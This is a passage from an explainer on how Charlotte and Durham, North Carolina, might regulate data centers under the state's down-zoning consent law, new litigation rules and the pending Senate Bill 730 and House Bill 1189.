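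A distance rule would also have to account for homes built later. Since August 11, state law has let owners in Charlotte, Raleigh and Cary redevelop commercial and light industrial land as housing by right, according to Brown (2026), in *North Carolina Land Use Client Alert*. A data center could meet the 500-foot rule when it opens and have apartments next door three years later. The rule would then either make the data center nonconforming, through no choice of its owner, or fail to protect the people in the apartments.

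### Rules that may avoid the problem

The down-zoning law applies only to zoning. A change to a subdivision ordinance, for example, cannot be a down-zoning, according to Joyce and colleagues. A general noise ordinance is also separate from zoning. But a city cannot avoid the law just by putting a rule in another chapter. Joyce and Lovelady advise officials to check whether a change outside the zoning code is in effect a zoning amendment. A "noise" rule that simply banned data centers within 500 feet of homes probably would be.

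A real noise limit could still give residents the quiet they wanted from the distance rule, though it wouldn't guarantee them distance from generator exhaust. In open air, a cooling unit that measures 90 decibels at 10 feet would have to be about 560 feet from a home to meet a limit of 55 decibels there. The operator could instead meet the limit by buying quieter equipment or building a wall, so the landowner with ten acres could keep using most of her land.

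A noise ordinance can also apply to existing data centers, and probably to the two approved hyperscale campuses. Approved projects are less certain because the North Carolina General Assembly's *Regulatory Reform Act of 2026* (2026) strengthened vested rights in August. An approved site-specific plan used to be protected only from later zoning rules, but it is now protected from all later land development regulations that would impair or delay the project. A noise limit that applies to every business in the city is probably not a development regulation, but a special limit for data centers might be.

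Both cities could require more information with each application, such as a noise study or water conservation plan, because this doesn't reduce density or remove a use. But if a project is allowed by right, the city can do little with a study unless it has a standard to compare it with. If a study predicts 70 decibels at the nearest house and the city's limit is 60, staff can require changes. Without a limit, staff have to approve the project even if the study shows it will be loud.

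The cities have more power when an owner asks for a rezoning, since the council can refuse. The owner also consents to any conditions, so the down-zoning law is not a problem if the city gets clear written consent. Joyce and Lovelady think the law may therefore push local governments toward conditional zoning.

Leland, a town near Wilmington, based its new rules on that power. It created a data center category, limited data centers to a district found only in one business park, and required conditional zoning even there, according to WilmingtonBiz (2026). The town had no data center proposals at the time. Durham could do the same, but owners of light industrial land could argue that they lost a use they already had. Charlotte would almost certainly face that argument in its eight districts.

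Cities can also make stricter rules optional. Charlotte already gives developers a bonus for green building certification. It could, for example, allow extra height for a data center that stays 500 feet from homes. An owner who preferred the old rules could keep them, so nobody would lose rights. But the bonus must be worth more to developers than the land they give up, and a company that wants a low, wide building has little use for extra height.

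Control over water and sewer connections also gives the cities some leverage, but it doesn't clearly let them cap a connected customer's water use.

### What Charlotte and Durham have proposed

Charlotte's staff sorted possible rules by what they believed the city had the power to do. The table is based on the August 3 slides.

| Subject | City can do | Under evaluation | City can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
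| Water | Require a water conservation plan | Regular reports on water use | Require a particular cooling system |
| Zoning | Require a community meeting or notices | Redefine data centers and add requirements for high-intensity ones | Remove districts that allow them |
| Noise | Require a noise plan and update the noise ordinance | Exact wording, including for low-frequency hum | Eliminate noise completely |
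| Light | Require a lighting study | Stricter limits on stray light and its color | Eliminate exterior lighting |
| Air | Require an air quality study | Allow fossil-fuel systems only for emergencies and tests | Change air standards without state or federal permission |

Staff also think the city can require an energy conservation plan and a decommissioning plan, which would explain what happens to the site after the data center closes.

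Most of the items in the "can do" column are paperwork, except mainly the noise ordinance. Redefining data centers could have a much larger effect, because Charlotte could then treat a 3 MW building differently from a 400 MW campus. However, staff warned about the down-zoning law in connection with that idea. The city can loosen its rules for small data centers without anyone's consent, but tightening them for large ones is difficult.

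Reviewing the plans would also cost money. Staff said zoning employees would probably need help from outside experts, and that the city still had to work out how to monitor compliance after a data center opens.

The task force has not published final recommendations. Charlotte plans for the group to review research and consolidate its proposals during the extension, while a consultant drafts detailed requirements and policy language. Because the task force wants a single package, the noise ordinance may have to wait for answers to the much harder zoning questions.

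Some residents want a rule that Charlotte probably cannot adopt. Antoinette Mingo, who lives less than two miles from a data center site on University City Boulevard, told WSOC-TV that data centers should not be in residential communities at all. The council can refuse to rezone residential land for them, as it could on Hood Road, but it cannot easily keep them out of commercial districts that border homes.

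Durham's staff expected to finish a draft in December but do not appear to have made one public. It might include conditions on cooling and backup power like those in Durham County's exemption. Those conditions would be harder to impose permanently than as terms for an exemption from a moratorium. If the state building code prevents Charlotte from requiring a particular cooling system, Durham can't require one either.

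Durham's replacement of its whole code may give the city another way to avoid the consent rule. State law's definition of a rezoning excludes repealing a city's entire zoning map and adopting a new one, so Durham could argue that a completely new map is not an "amendment" that needs consent. That argument would be risky. Joyce and Lovelady treat new ordinances and maps as covered by the consent rule, and the town of Mills River got a special state law so it could adopt its own unified development ordinance. The town might not have needed that law if replacing a code clearly avoided the down-zoning law.

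### Why a legal mistake now costs more

In July 2026 the legislature made it easier for developers to sue over local rules, through changes in the state budget (Session Law 2026-41) that took effect on July 1. NCBarBlog's *North Carolina’s 2026 Budget Bill Makes Sweeping Changes to Land Use* describes the changes as a significant shift in the balance of power between local governments and the people they regulate.

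Permit choice now covers rezoning applications, including conditional ones, which may help American Tower. It is unclear whether the change covers a petition filed in October 2025. If it does, Charlotte's new standards might not automatically apply to the Hood Road project.

The council would still have strong leverage, because permit choice decides which rules apply to a petition but doesn't oblige the council to approve it. If American Tower insisted on the old rules, members could vote no unless the company accepted a noise limit as a condition. The council lacks this leverage over by-right projects, which don't need its vote.

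Developers also have three years to challenge the text of a development regulation, up from one. If Charlotte adopts data center rules in October 2027, it could face lawsuits over them until at least October 2030. The deadline for challenging a change to the zoning map is still 60 days.

Trade groups can now sue on behalf of their members if at least one member could have sued. They can't claim damages that depend on one company's losses, but they can ask a court to strike down a rule. A company that wants to build in Charlotte might not want to start by suing the city, so a trade group can sue instead.

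Courts must also order a city or county that is found liable in this kind of case to pay the challenger's legal fees. According to Parker Poe's *Key Changes to North Carolina's Land Use and Development Laws* (2026), before July courts had to do so mainly in permit choice and vested rights cases, or when a city broke an unambiguous limit on its power. The older rule gave cities some protection where the law was unclear, and the down-zoning law is unclear in many places. A city that loses a case over one of those unclear points now has to pay both sides' lawyers.

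Two other changes could matter especially in Durham. An owner who disagrees with a staff decision can go to court without first appealing to the local board of adjustment. An owner can also ask the city in writing how its rules apply to a particular set of facts, and the city must answer in writing. That answer binds both sides unless a board or court changes it.

The owner of a light industrial lot could use that process to ask whether Durham's code allows a data center there. The pause might not prevent the request, since an answer is not permission to build. If staff say yes, they weaken the city's argument that data centers are a new use. If they say no, the owner can challenge that answer in court, and the city may have to defend its position before it has finished the new rules.

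### What Senate Bill 730 would change

State legislators could give the cities more power or regulate data centers themselves. Senate Bill 730, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), mostly regulates them directly. It covers data centers with a peak demand of 100 MW or more and counts all the connected buildings on a campus together, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting up a project. Charlotte's two hyperscale campuses meet that threshold, but Digital Uptown and American Tower's project are far below it.

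A developer would have to study how noise from the site would affect homes and schools within 500 feet of its boundary before a city could approve a rezoning, special use permit or building permit. The city could also require studies of water, air quality, heat and other effects. Because the requirement covers building permits, it would also apply to by-right projects.

Officials would use the studies to check whether a project complies with existing noise and zoning rules, but the studies would not give a city new power to reject it. A by-right campus could still meet every local rule even if its heat study had alarming results. The bill states that it does not limit existing local zoning authority, but it would not restore any of the authority that cities lost in 2024.

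The bill would do more about cooling, which Charlotte says it has no power to regulate. State environmental regulators would have to ban systems that evaporate water as a "primary method" of removing heat. They could also require closed-loop cooling or reclaimed water where supplies are a concern. The operator of a hybrid system that evaporates water only on the hottest days might argue that evaporation is not its primary method, even though the water system is under the most strain on those days.

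The bill would require each large data center to sign a contract with its utility that protects other customers from higher power costs. The contract would need a minimum charge, a term long enough for the utility to recover its extra costs, financial protection against default, and terms for ending service early. Utilities would also have to report how much power each data center contracted for and used, which would help regulators spot inflated forecasts.

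The bill would stop local governments from offering economic incentives to attract these data centers, and no public body could use eminent domain to take land for one. It would also restrict ownership by people and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

The House approved the bill 69–44 on June 3, in the second of three required readings (ABC11, *NC bill would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades*, 2026). Wagner (2026) reports in *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill* that the bill then passed the House, and calls it the state's most sweeping effort so far to regulate data center development.

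Much of the opposition concerned its energy provisions. Under these provisions, state regulators could not let a utility retire a large coal or gas plant until they had approved construction of a nuclear plant of at least 1,000 MW. Supporters can argue that closing plants while demand is growing would risk shortages. Critics fear that the rule would keep coal plants running longer, because a delay to one nuclear project could hold up every large retirement in the state.

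Duke Energy has already suggested running its Belews Creek plant, which burns coal and gas, until the end of 2040 and then replacing it with a small modular nuclear reactor. These reactors usually produce about 300 MW or less, so one would not meet the bill's requirement.

The bill would also order a study of how the state's 2050 goal of carbon-neutral electricity affects what customers pay for power, and whether legislators should change the goal, but it would not repeal it. Environmental groups still have reason to be wary, because a study that counts the cost of cutting emissions but not the cost of climate damage would probably make the goal look too expensive.

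Katey Zimmerman, who advocates for the Pamlico and Tar rivers at Sound Rivers, opposed the bill even though it would limit evaporative cooling. She said that its steps on data centers were incomplete, that some sections seemed designed to win bipartisan support, and that "the bad seems to be outweighing the good" (Weston, 2026, *Local water protection nonprofit*).

### House Bill 1189's statewide pause

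House Bill 1189 would stop state agencies and local governments from issuing permits for new data centers of 100 MW or more from August 1, 2026, to August 1, 2028. The UNC School of Government's bill summary, *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026), lists Representatives Loftis, Ward and Harrison as sponsors. The bill would give the North Carolina Collaboratory, a state research organization, $200,000 to study data centers' effects on the power grid, water, air, noise and property values. The report would be due on December 1, 2027, leaving legislators eight months to act before the pause ended.

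The bill would also require data centers to apply each year for their sales tax exemptions and disclose information about their operations. Existing sites would have to provide five years of records. That would give the state a much better estimate of what the exemptions cost.

One objection to Charlotte's pause is that it just sends large projects to another county. A statewide pause would prevent that, although the projects could still leave the state. It would not replace either city's pause, because both cities also stop projects well below the state bill's 100 MW threshold. American Tower's 3 MW building, for example, could go ahead under the bill.

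### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The latest version of Senate Bill 730 is from June 3. The bill began in the Senate, which would have to agree to the House's changes. House Bill 1189 went to the House rules committee on May 5 and does not seem to have moved since.

Both bills also contain dates that are now past. House Bill 1189's pause was meant to start in August, and Senate Bill 730 gave state regulators until September 1 to write the cooling rules. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the newly elected legislature convenes in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them.

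The down-zoning law also appears to be unchanged. In 2025, legislators filed bills to restore local governments' power to down-zone, some statewide and others for particular places. One of them, House Bill 263, *Down-Zoning/Person & Durham Cos* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2025), would cover the city and county of Durham. A newer bill to amend the law for Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, went to the Senate rules committee on April 27 (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026). In May, coastal senators tried to restore the power in five counties with military bases. Mills River's exemption is the only one known to have passed.

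The legislature has mostly been reducing local authority. Besides the July and August changes, it barred most local governments from requiring a minimum number of parking spaces, starting in January 2027. Brown, a lawyer at a firm that represents developers, described these laws as part of a continuing effort to reduce the hurdles that local governments impose. Council member JD Mazuera Arias's hope that the state will return some of Charlotte's authority therefore looks optimistic, unless the new legislature sees the issue differently.

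Durham's pause ends in May 2027, possibly before the legislature decides, because the regular session in odd-numbered years often continues into the summer. Charlotte's pause can last until October, so its council may know what the state has decided before it has to vote on its own rules.
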